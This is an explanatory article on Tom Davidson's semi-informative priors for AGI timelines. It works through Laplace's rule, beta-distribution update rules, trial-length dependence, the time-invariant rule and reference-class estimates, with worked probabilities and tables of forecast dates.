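# Semi-informative priors over AI timelines: how they are built and how the choice of prior moves the forecast dates

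## What a prior over AI timelines is, and why Laplace's rule gives a poor one

A prior over AI timelines is a set of probabilities that a forecaster assigns to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, before looking at how AI systems work or how good they have become. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a probability and raises or lowers it according to how well the evidence fits each possibility. The term "semi-informative prior" comes from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) and means a prior based on common sense and the record of comparable projects.

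Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A system that matched a good lawyer at a thousand times the lawyer's fee would therefore not count. Either a single general agent or a collection of narrow programs that together covered all the tasks would count. The probabilities are degrees of belief, so "10% by 2036" describes how confident a reasonable person should be, not an objective chance.

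### Where the method came from

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, published Davidson's report on March 25, 2021. The organisation funds technical and policy work on the risks of advanced AI, and it wanted to estimate when such AI might arrive. Its staff used several approaches. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra was estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody could afford that much. Davidson set aside everything AI researchers had achieved and asked what the history of other technologies suggests.

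Most of the results concern the end of 2036. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10%, and Davidson used the same end date so that readers could compare his own figure, about 8%, with Karnofsky's. The comparison is loose. Transformative AI is AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, whereas Davidson defines AGI by the tasks it can do. Karnofsky's 20 years also began in 2016, while Davidson's probabilities assume that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

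### The person in isolation

Davidson frames the problem as a thought experiment. Most people date the start of AI as a field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The workshop proposal rested on the conjecture that one could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, so something like AGI was an aim from the beginning. Suppose someone went into isolation that year and has since received a yearly update on how many researcher-years have gone into AI, how much computation the researchers have used, and whether anyone has built AGI. Up to the start of 2021, the answer to the last question has always been "no". What probability should this person give to AGI by 2036, or by any later year?

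The isolated person has never heard of chess programs or language models, so they can't reason about which problems remain. This means they can't use what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the inside view in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which is forecasting by mapping out the steps of the case at hand and estimating how long each will take. Cotra's work on computation is an inside-view forecast, and so is any argument that starts from how capable today's best systems are and how fast they are improving.

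The alternative is the outside view, Kahneman's term for a forecast from similar past cases. A homeowner who wants to know how long a new kitchen will take can add up the plumber's days and the tiler's days, or she can ask how long her neighbours' kitchens took. Those kitchens are her reference class, the past cases she judges similar enough to her own to suggest its odds. AGI has no such close precedents, so Davidson's shorter companion post, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, extends "outside view" to cover looser analogies. AGI is the goal of a well-funded scientific field, and such fields have often reached ambitious goals. AGI would also transform work and society, and technologies that do so are very rare. The first analogy makes AGI seem more likely and the second less likely, so a forecaster has to weigh them.

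Davidson argues that an outside-view prior is useful even when inside-view evidence exists, because inside-view forecasts require hard judgements about complicated matters, and the forecaster may be wrong about which steps AGI needs. The prior gives a starting point. Someone whose prior is 5% can then ask whether everything else they know about AI points higher, lower or neither. (The 5% is technically a posterior, because it takes in the failure to build AGI up to 2020, but Davidson calls it a "prior" because so much evidence is still to come.) Such a prior would be pointless for the release date of the next iPhone once Apple had announced it, and would add little for the number of transistors on a chip, where anyone can measure past progress and extrapolate. It is useful for AGI to the extent that one distrusts such measurements there.

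### What "semi-informative" lets in

Davidson explicitly lists what the prior may and may not use. It may use the facts that a serious scientific field set out to build AGI in 1956 and that research in science and engineering has produced many large advances over the last few centuries. It may also use the judgement of most relevant experts that AGI is possible in principle, and the expectation that AGI would have a massive impact. Past trends and future projections of the inputs to AI research (years spent, number of researchers and amount of computation) are allowed too, as are some intuitions about which forecasts would look silly. For instance, a forecaster with no inside knowledge shouldn't think AGI is ten times more likely to arrive in the 2050s than in the 2060s, and should think success in the next year is less likely after 500 years of failure than after 50.

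Davidson (2021) excludes from the prior all the achievements and methods of AI research, and with them any attempt to extrapolate progress or to compare AI systems with people. This rules out even the judgement that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off. It also rules out estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, estimates of how much computation AGI needs, comparisons between AI architectures and the brain, arguments from physical limits, theorems from computer science, and the dates that AI researchers expect.

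The division between the two lists is not perfectly clear. The admitted list includes expert opinion on whether AGI is possible, but not on when it will arrive. Davidson also notes that the first item on that list is open to objection, because in 1956 AI was arguably a new area of computer science that might have turned out to be a fad, so treating it as a serious field on a par with physics relies on knowledge from later years.

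The versions of the method that measure effort in computation follow the rule even less strictly. Davidson sets one of their inputs using OpenAI's finding about how quickly image-recognition algorithms became more efficient, and he concedes that this is not strictly allowed. Other versions start from estimates of the computation inside a human brain, or over the whole course of evolution, and these estimates are hard to separate from the excluded question of how much computation AGI needs. He writes that these versions depart "somewhat from the spirit of the report" but keeps them because they gave broadly similar answers. The results that count only years are therefore the best starting point for a reader who wants the pure outside view.

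### Laplace's rule of succession

With so little evidence, the natural first step is to look for a formula designed for people who know only a record of successes and failures. Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied one with his sunrise problem, which is to work out how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know about the universe is that it has risen on each of the *N* days so far.

If we estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow by the fraction of past days on which it rose, we get *N* out of *N*, or 100%. This is too confident when *N* is small, since three sunrises don't make a fourth certain. For AGI, the same method gives zero successes in *N* years, and so a probability of zero for every future year. It would give the same result for any technology not yet invented.

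Laplace instead supposed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*. To express ignorance about *p*, he spread belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Under this uniform prior, *p* is as likely to lie between 0.50 and 0.51 as between 0 and 0.01, and its average value is 1/2. If *p* were 0.9, the chance of ten failures in a row would be one in ten billion; if *p* were 0.01, it would be about 90%. Seeing ten failures in a row therefore shifts nearly all the belief in high values of *p* to low ones.

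The exact result takes one line. For a given *p*, the chance of *N* straight failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bayes' theorem weights each value of *p* by that amount, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is the new average of *p*, where both integrals run from 0 to 1:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* = [1/((*N* + 1)(*N* + 2))] ÷ [1/(*N* + 1)] = 1/(*N* + 2)

When the record also contains successes, the same calculation gives (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule adds two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and then takes the fraction of successes. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, motivates the addition by suggesting that someone who knows both outcomes are possible is in much the same position as someone who has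 already seen one of each.

To apply the rule to AGI, let each calendar year be a trial and let success mean that somebody builds AGI. From 1957 to 2020 there were 64 trials and 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on down. The probability that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

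because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. (Davidson's full report prints the last factor as 81/82, which would make seventeen years; the companion post has it right, and the rounded answer is much the same.)

The same cancellation works for any horizon. After *N* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is *k*/(*N* + *k* + 1). With 64 failures, this reaches 50% when *k* is 65, in the year 2085, and Davidson's figure for 2120 is 61%. The rule therefore gives any run of failures an even chance of lasting about as long again.

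Before Davidson, Fallenstein and Mennen had used Laplace's rule as one argument for a Pareto distribution, which is long-tailed, over the arrival date of AGI. The problem with the rule is the forecast it would have given at the start, even though its forecast of 20% by 2036 doesn't look absurd.

### What the rule implied in 1956

Before any trial has taken place, *N* is zero and the rule gives a probability of 1/2. Someone at Dartmouth who used it would have put the chance of AGI within a year at 50%, and the chance within ten years, by the end of 1966, at 10/11, or about 91%.

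People in 1956 already knew that highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and usually don't succeed in their first ten. Laplace's rule cannot take that knowledge into account, so this objection to it does not depend on hindsight.

The 64 years of failure since 1956 have corrected only part of the rule's early optimism. If the isolated person had started at 1/100 instead of 1/2 and then watched the same 64 failures, Davidson's generalised version of the rule would put the chance for 2021 at 1/164 and the chance by 2036 at about 9%. Laplace's rule gives 20% by 2036, more than twice as much, and the whole difference comes from the starting probability assumed in 1956. Sixty-four failures are strong evidence against a prior that makes almost immediate success likely but weak evidence against one that implies a wait of about a century, so the choice between them still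 matters a great deal in 2021.

Laplace's rule also makes the forecast depend on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year the right length. With two-year trials, the rule gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first decade; with one-month trials, it gives 99%. The facts are the same in both cases, so a sound forecast shouldn't change.

The choice of trial length distorts the rule's predictions for the early years but barely changes the later ones. If *t* years have failed so far and each trial lasts *u* years, the chance of success in the next *T* years is *T*/(*t* + *T* + *u*). In 1956 *t* is zero, so the chance approaches 1 as the trials get shorter. With short enough trials, the rule would have made AGI almost certain within days. By the end of 2020 *t* is 64, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 19.8% with yearly trials and 20.0% with monthly ones. For anyone who only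 wants a forecast today, this is the lesser of the two faults. But a formula that can give any probability from 83% to near-certainty for the same decade can't tell us how hard AGI should have looked in 1956, and the starting number depends on that judgement. Davidson's remedy is to fix the prior by a claim about a stretch of time, such as a 10% chance of AGI within the first 20 years of effort. Dividing the years into months then produces more trials with a smaller chance in each, and the two changes cancel.

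### Other ways of knowing nothing

Statisticians have proposed other ways to express ignorance besides Laplace's even spread. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, on the idea that many events are almost sure to happen or almost sure not to. It adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, where Laplace adds one of each. Because it adds less imaginary evidence, real failures lower the estimate faster. After *N* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(2*N* + 2), which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, starting from *N* = 0.

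That still gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year. The chance that all of the first ten years fail is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × 19/20, or about 18%, which leaves an 82% chance of AGI within a decade. Davidson calls this lower than Laplace's figure but still unreasonably high, which seems right. With monthly trials, the chance of AGI within a decade rises to about 95%.

The Haldane prior adds no imaginary trials, so its estimate is the observed fraction of successes. This is the method that gave certainty after three sunrises, and Davidson traces it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Before any evidence, the prior's average is again 1/2 if one treats it as the limit of adding ever smaller but equal amounts of imaginary success and failure. A single failure then reduces the estimate to zero, so an isolated person using this prior would have given AGI even odds in 1956 and no chance from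 the end of 1957 onward.

| Prior | Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years | AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | two years | 83% | 20% |
| Laplace | one year | 91% | 20% |
| Laplace | one month | 99% | 20% |
| Jeffreys | one year | 82% | 11% |
| Jeffreys | one month | 95% | 11% |
| Haldane | one year | 50% | 0% |

The last column shows that assuming ignorance does not settle the forecast, because three priors that are all meant to express it give a 20%, 11% and zero chance of AGI by 2036.

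Laplace's rule starts with a probability of 1/2, which comes from symmetry. With no information about the subject, "AGI arrives this year" and "AGI does not arrive this year" look interchangeable, so each gets half. Davidson points out that the rule would make the same predictions if one replaced "AGI" with building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat. Only past failures lower the probability, so someone who has never tried to touch a goat and someone who has never tried to build the ladder would both get even odds on their first attempt.

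Davidson's companion post gives a more everyday example. If a new building has stood for a month, Laplace's rule implies that it will probably last about another month. Nobody believes this, because everyone knows roughly how long buildings stand, and that knowledge doesn't depend on this building's age. After this exercise, Davidson distrusted priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry and preferred to base the starting number on reference classes wherever he could find them.

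Davidson allows that the rule works tolerably well when something has already lasted much longer than anyone had reason to expect, because the run of failures then outweighs whatever one believed at the outset. AI research is not such a case, since 64 years is not an extraordinary wait for an ambitious technology. Davidson lists eleven large research efforts that succeeded, and their median time to completion was 75 years.

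## How four inputs become a probability for each year

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster change four inputs that the Laplace calculation for AGI fixed. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The number of virtual, or imaginary, successes controls how fast failures lower the chance of success on later trials, and Laplace's rule sets it at 1. The start-time is the date from which failures count, which the Laplace calculation set at 1956. The trial definition is the amount of effort that counts as one trial, which the calculation set at a calendar year. A choice of all four inputs is an update rule.

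To get from an update rule to a forecast, the forecaster works in this order:

1. Choose the four inputs.
2. Count the trials that have failed since the start-time. With yearly trials from 1956, there were 64 by the end of 2020.
3. Lower the chance of success to allow for those failures.
4. Count the trials still to come before the year of interest and combine their chances, lowering the chance a little more after each further failure.

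### Replacing the uniform prior

Laplace's even spread of belief over *p*, the unknown chance that a trial succeeds, has an average of 1/2, so anyone who wants to start lower needs a spread that piles up near zero. The beta distribution is a family of such spreads, and two numbers pick out each member. Write *v* for the number of virtual successes and *f* for the number of virtual failures. The weight on each value of *p* is then proportional to

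*p*^(*v* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*f* − 1)

and the average value of *p* is *v*/(*v* + *f*), the fraction of the imaginary trials that succeeded. Setting both numbers to 1 makes the expression constant, which gives Laplace's even spread. Setting both to 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior.

This family of distributions is easy to update. After *n* failures, Bayes' theorem multiplies the expression above by (1 − *p*)^*n*. The result is another beta distribution, with the *n* real failures added to the *f* imaginary ones, and the chance that the next trial succeeds becomes *v*/(*v* + *f* + *n*).

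Davidson rewrites this in terms of the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/*N*, then *v* + *f* must equal *vN*, and dividing top and bottom by *v* gives

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The denominator, *N* + *n*/*v*, measures how hard AGI looks. *N* is how hard it looked before anybody tried, and *n*/*v* is how much the failures since then have added to that. With *N* = 300, one virtual success and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364, or 0.27%, compared with 0.33% before any failures.

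The model assumes that *p* is constant. Each year without AGI lowers the forecaster's estimate of *p*, because it suggests that AGI was probably harder all along than it seemed. The estimate falls proportionally less if it was low to begin with. Davidson imagines a traveller in an unfamiliar country who sees no rain for ten days. If she first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, she lowers her estimate to 1/12. If she started at 1/50, she lowers it only to 1/60, because she expected a dry spell anyway. With one virtual success, it takes *N* failures to halve an estimate that began at 1/*N*. Someone who started at 1/300 in 1956 would therefore need to see failures every year until 2256 before their estimate of the yearly chance fell to 1/600.

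A high starting estimate followed by failures can produce the same distribution as a lower starting estimate with no failures. With one virtual success, a person who started at 1/10 and saw ten failures has the same beta distribution as a person who started at 1/20 and has seen no trials yet, so the two will make the same forecasts from then on.

Two forecasters can agree on the chance of success in the next trial and still respond differently to evidence. Suppose both start at 1/200, one with a single virtual success and the other with ten. After 200 failures, the first is at 1/400 and the second is at 1/220. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), a statistical paper on the sunrise problem, criticizes Laplace's and Jeffreys's answers on related grounds, arguing that a single predictive probability doesn't properly account for the uncertainty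 in estimating *p*. The width of the beta distribution represents that uncertainty. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, 80% of the probability lies between yearly chances of about 1/2800 and 1/130. The 1/300 is therefore an average over a wide range of opinions about how hard AGI is, and someone can adopt it without claiming to know the true yearly chance to within a factor of ten.

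Davidson considered measuring resistance to evidence by the total number of virtual trials, successes and failures together, but decided against it. Suppose the total is 20. A forecaster who starts at 1/2 then has ten virtual successes, and ten real failures lower the estimate to 1/3. One who starts at 1/500 has only 0.04 of a virtual success, and the same ten failures lower the estimate to 1/750. That drop is too large, because ten failures should not surprise someone who thought the odds were 1 in 500. Holding *v*, the number of virtual successes, at 10 lowers the estimate only to 1/501. With *v* as the input, a forecaster can change the first-trial probability without changing how much the failures add to the denominator.

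All of this mathematics existed before 2021. Several statisticians and philosophers had already proposed beta distributions as a generalisation of Laplace's rule, and Davidson traces the idea of virtual observations to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap's rule started from the "logical width" of a proposition, the fraction of possibilities in which it is true. With one virtual success, Carnap's system and Davidson's are mathematically equivalent. Davidson knew of no earlier work that also treated the start-time and the trial definition as choices.

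### The chance of AGI within a given number of years

A forecaster usually wants the chance over a period rather than in a single year. With one virtual success, the answer is short. After *n* failures the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(*N* + *n*), so it fails with probability (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). If it does fail, the denominator for the following trial goes up by one. The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is therefore

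(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The factors cancel as they did for Laplace's rule, leaving (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtracting from 1 gives

chance of success within *m* more trials = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. For Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300, which he bases on reference classes, the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 give

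16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 = 4.2%

Davidson's best guess for the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%, based on a first-trial probability of a third of one percent. Epoch AI's explainer mistakenly gives 4% as his best guess for the first-trial probability.

The same formula also gives the forecast that each prior would have made in 1956, by setting *n* to zero and *m* to 64.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2020, as seen in 1956 | AGI in 2021, after failure to 2020 | AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
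|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 57% | 0.88% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 0.61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 0.27% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 6% | 0.09% | 1.5% |

The 1956 column shows how surprising it is, under each prior, that AGI had not arrived by 2020. Laplace's rule made AGI by then almost certain, whereas a prior of 1/300 gave it only an 18% chance and 1/1000 only 6%. The decades without AGI therefore explain very little of a sceptic's 1.5% chance by 2036. Nearly all of that low figure comes from having thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

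Doubling a small first-trial probability nearly doubles the chance of AGI by 2036, because past failures do little to lower an estimate that starts low. Going from 1/1000 to 1/500, for example, raises the chance from 1.5% to 2.8%. Doubling a larger first-trial probability has less effect, because the same failures lower a high starting estimate proportionally more. Going from 1/100 to 1/50 raises the chance from 8.9% to only 12%.

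Davidson also started from Laplace's values and changed one input at a time. The chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 7% to 43% with different start-times and from 14% to 71% with different trial definitions. Cutting the virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowered it from 20% to 11%, and cutting the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/10,000 lowered it from 20% to under 0.2%. He warns that the individual figures aren't trustworthy, since most keep Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, and the first three ranges become much narrower at a more sensible value. Of the four inputs, only the first-trial probability can make the forecast very low by itself.

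The table mixes two kinds of probability. The chance for 2021 is conditional: it supposes that every earlier year failed. Someone in 1956 could also have asked for the unconditional chance that AGI would first arrive in 2021, which requires 64 failures followed by a success. At 1/300 the chance of 64 failures is 299/363, or 82%, and multiplying by 1/364 gives 0.23%, a little under the conditional 0.27%. In general, with one virtual success and *f* = *N* − 1 virtual failures, the unconditional chance that the first success comes on trial *n* is

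*f*/((*f* + *n* − 1)(*f* + *n*))

Listing these chances for every *n* produces a beta-geometric distribution, which is the full forecast that an update rule implies. The first trial is always the most likely date, and every later one is less likely than the one before. Even so, AGI is unlikely to arrive in the first year if the chance is 1/300, or a third of one percent.

### From probabilities to dates

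Turning the formula round gives the year by which the chance reaches any chosen level. The chance reaches one half when *m* equals *N* + *n* − 1, one quarter when *m* is a third of that, and 10% when *m* is a ninth. Before any failures, the median wait is simply *N* − 1 trials, which makes the first-trial probability easy to interpret: 1/300 amounts to an even chance of success within 299 years. (With half a virtual success, the chance over about the same period is 42%.)

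The dates below use an updated count of failed years, *n* = 70, which includes 2026 although it has not quite ended. Using this count assumes that no existing system meets Davidson's definition of AGI, which has to be checked against evidence outside the prior.

| First-trial probability | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2034 | 2050 | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 2040 | 2066 | 2145 |
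| 1/100 | 2045 | 2083 | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 2067 | 2149 | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 2145 | 2383 | 3095 |

Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/1000 delays the 10% date by a century and the median by nine centuries. The medians in the lower rows are hard to take seriously as forecasts, because they depend on people continuing to attempt AGI at the same yearly rate for centuries. The 10% dates depend much less on the far future and are more useful for most decisions. But they still range from 2034 to 2145, even with the start-time, virtual successes and trial definition held fixed.

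The forecast dates also move later with each year that passes without AGI. Someone who began at 1/300 in 1956 would have put the median at 2255. After 70 years without AGI, the median has moved 140 years, to 2395. Each failed year makes the median wait a year longer, and that wait also starts a year later, so the median date moves two years later. The 10% date moves only about one year and six weeks later, because each failed year adds a ninth of a year to that wait.

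### Fixed and moving deadlines

The 4.2% figure is out of date because 2036 is now ten years away instead of sixteen. With 70 failures and ten years left, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 10/379, or 2.6%.

The denominator is still 379, because each year that passes before a fixed deadline moves one trial from the future to the past and leaves *n* + *m* unchanged. Only the numerator shrinks. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by a given date therefore falls in proportion to the years remaining, whatever the first-trial probability. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, every entry in the 2036 column falls by three eighths. Laplace's 20% becomes 12%, and the 8.9% for a first-trial probability of 1/100 becomes 5.6%.

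Almost all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having fewer years in which to succeed. If the window stays sixteen years long, the chance at 1/300 hardly changes. It was 4.22% at the end of 2020 and is 16/385, or 4.16%, at the end of 2026. Only that small drop reflects the evidence from six more failures.

Someone who confuses the two kinds of deadline may repeat "4% by 2036" in 2026, which overstates what the prior implies, or may see the figure fall to 2.6% and wrongly conclude that the prior has become less favorable to AGI. For readers who are sure AGI won't arrive in the next few years, Davidson also suggests assuming in advance that those years will pass without it. When he did this for the years up to 2025, his combined forecast for AGI by 2036, based on several update rules, fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

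### Why the average wait is infinite

The tables give medians rather than expected dates for AGI because the expected wait is infinite with one virtual success or fewer. If the yearly chance of success is *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* years, which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The overall expected wait is the average of 1/*p* over all possible values of *p*, and with so few virtual successes, values near zero get enough weight to make that average infinite.

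With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the average wait is infinite. The beta distribution gives about a 0.03% chance that *p* is below one in a million, and the expected waits in those cases exceed a million years. Values of *p* between one in ten million and one in a million add about 690 years to the average. The next tenfold range down is a tenth as likely but has waits ten times as long, so it adds another 690 years, as does every range below it. With less than one virtual success, even more of the probability lies near zero. With two virtual successes, extreme values are rare enough that the average is finite, at about 600 years for a first-trial probability of 1/300.

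Real failures can't change this, because they increase *f* but not *v*. The median is always well defined, because it doesn't depend on whether the slow half of cases take a thousand years or a billion. Davidson considers the long tail appropriate for someone deeply unsure how hard AGI is to develop, since it might take a very long time.

His report includes a table of the probability in this tail for a first-trial probability of 1/300, and part of it is wrong. With one virtual success, the chance of still having no AGI after *x* years of effort is 299/(299 + *x*). That gives 50% after 300 years, 20% after 1,200 and 0.4% after 80,000, matching the table. After 150,000 years it gives 0.2%, but the table has 0.02%, and the three later entries in the same column are also about ten times too low. The error is visible without the formula, because the table's probability falls by a factor of 20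 between 80,000 and 150,000 years, while the time less than doubles.

| Years of effort without AGI | One virtual success, as printed | One virtual success, corrected | Half a virtual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 150,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 600,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 1.2 million | 0.002% | 0.02% | 1.1% |

The column for half a virtual success was correct. The error doesn't affect any forecast for this century, but it makes the tail for one virtual success look much thinner than it is.

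### Removing the dependence on the length of a trial

The new formula can still depend on the length of a trial, as Laplace's rule did, if the user doesn't adjust the first-trial probability to match. Someone who keeps that probability at 1/300 but changes the trial from a year to a month will count 768 failures up to 2020 and 192 trials from then to 2036, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 15%. She has unintentionally adopted a far more optimistic starting point, since a 1/300 chance each month is much higher than a 1/300 chance each year.

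With Davidson's remedy, the formula gives the same chance of AGI by 2036 whether trials are yearly or monthly. If the fixed point is a 10% chance of AGI within the first 20 years, yearly trials require 20/(*N* + 19) = 10%, so *N* is 181. The chance by 2036, given failure up to 2020, is then 16/260, or 6.2%. Monthly trials require 240/(*N* + 239) = 10%, so *N* is 2,161, and the chance by 2036 is 192/3,120, also 6.2%.

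One can also do away with trials altogether and treat effort as continuous. In place of a chance per trial, let AGI have an unknown rate of arrival *r* per unit of effort, so that the chance of no success during *x* units is e^(−*rx*). The counterpart of the beta distribution is the gamma distribution, which gives each rate a weight proportional to *r*^(*v* − 1) × e^(−*br*). Its average rate is *v*/*b*. To match an initial rate of 1/*N* per unit, *b* must equal *vN*. Averaging e^(−*rx*) over this distribution gives

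chance of no success after *x* units = (*b*/(*b* + *x*))^*v*

After *t* units of failure, the forecaster replaces *b* with *b* + *t*, just as she added failures to *f* before. With *N* = 300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036 is 1 − 364/380, or 4.21%. The version with yearly trials gives 4.22%.

Here *b* is an amount of effort, so it has a unit. At 1/300 it is 300 years, or 3,600 months. Changing the unit multiplies *b*, *t* and *x* by the same number, which cancels in the ratio. The number of virtual successes has no unit, so it doesn't change. The continuous form is also convenient because it is a single short expression for any value of *v*, whereas the product of yearly failures simplifies this much only when *v* is a whole number.

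Davidson agrees that a continuous framework would be cleaner in theory, and says he used trials because they are easier to explain. To check that this didn't distort his results, he made the trials so small that shrinking them further made no difference. For example, in the versions that count research, he describes a trial as a 1% increase in total research but calculates with increases of 0.01%.

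### The time-invariant Laplace rule

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a way to remove the dependence on trial length without choosing a first-trial probability. They illustrate the dependence with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives her 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Finer divisions move the answer toward one half.

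Sevilla and Erdil trace the disagreement to the priors. Before looking at any data, the chief seismologist has given a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while her assistant, who starts by giving each year a 1/2 chance of being quiet, has given the decade only 1/11. They therefore look for a prior over the rate of earthquakes that doesn't depend on the unit of time. The only such prior assigns each rate *r* a weight proportional to 1/*r*. Every tenfold range of rates is then equally likely, so a rate between 1/100 and 1/10 a year is as likely as one between 1/10 and 1 a year. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the weights don't add up to 1, but updating on data can sometimes produce a proper distribution. After *S* events in a period *T*, the chance of none during a further period *t* is (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*).

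Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile will have no more earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above before 2030. Using the three that struck between 2010 and 2015, they get 38%, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. When they go back to 1906 and use fourteen earthquakes, they get 44%, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 40%. With several successes, the choice between these priors is fairly unimportant.

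AGI has no successes, and there the formula breaks down. With *S* = 0 it makes the chance of no event equal to 1 for ever, the same absurdity that the Haldane prior produced. Sevilla and Erdil repair it by going back to Laplace's rule and letting the length of a trial shrink to zero, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. The chance of no success during a further period *t* then becomes

1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

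They also derive the same expression from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. Both repairs in effect add one virtual success. For consistency, they recommend adding it even when there are real successes, unless the observation period was chosen to begin with a success.

With *T* = 64 and *t* = 16, the rule gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2036, the same as Laplace's. If the years of failure are counted up to 2026, it gives 12.5% by 2036 and a median of 2096. The rule is the continuous form above with *v* = 1 and *b* = 0. The forecaster starts with no opinion about how long AGI should take, so the forecast's timescale depends only on how long efforts to build it have failed so far.

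The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule does not depend on the unit of time, but it still gives too high a probability of AGI early on. After one year of AI research, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI in the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. In those cases they recommend an approach like Davidson's, though they find his choice of one virtual success less well motivated than his use of reference classes.

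The simpler rule, which leaves out *b*, is a good approximation only when the effort has already failed for much longer than *b*. If *b* is 300 years and the effort has failed for 3,000, the chance of success in the next 300 is 8.3% with *b* included and 9.1% without it, which is close enough for most purposes. By 2020, AI research had failed to produce AGI for only 64 years, so leaving out the same 300 years raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 20%.

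## Setting the first-trial probability from reference classes

The 300 years that separate a forecast of 4.2% from one of 20% are a judgement about how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. Davidson bases that judgement on the record of other difficult projects, in three steps:

1. List reference classes that bear on how difficult AGI is likely to be.
2. For each class, use data and intuition to estimate the first-trial probability, or at least to put a floor or a ceiling on it.
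3. Weigh the results by how relevant each class is to AGI, with a formula or without one.

Davidson illustrates the steps with made-up numbers. Suppose 25% of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years of effort, which suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/60. Suppose also that technologies with an effect on automation comparable to AGI's appear less than once a century, which puts the annual probability below 1/100. Finally, suppose scientific fields reach ambitious goals within 50 years more than 5% of the time, which puts the probability above roughly 1/1000. Someone who sees AGI as a large collection of computer science problems rather than a single one can give the 1/60 little weight and settle on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. Davidson later reaches the same range from real evidence, so the example is easy to confuse with his actual argument.

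### From a success rate to a first-trial probability

History offers too few first-year successes to count, as Epoch AI points out. Forecasters therefore start from a longer period, such as the share of projects that succeed within 50 or 100 years, and work backwards. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the chance of success in the first *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *m* − 1). If that chance is *q*, then

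*N* = *m*(1 − *q*)/*q* + 1

A 25% success rate within 100 years gives *N* = 100 × 3 + 1 = 301, or a first-trial probability of about 1/300. Dividing 25% by 100 would give 1/400, and assuming the same chance every year would give about 1/350. The formula gives a higher first-trial probability than either because it lowers the yearly chance after each failure, so the early years need higher chances to reach the same total.

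| First-trial probability | Success within 30 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 38% | 51% | 67% |
| 1/100 | 23% | 34% | 50% |
| 1/300 | 9% | 14% | 25% |
| 1/1000 | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 1/3000 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

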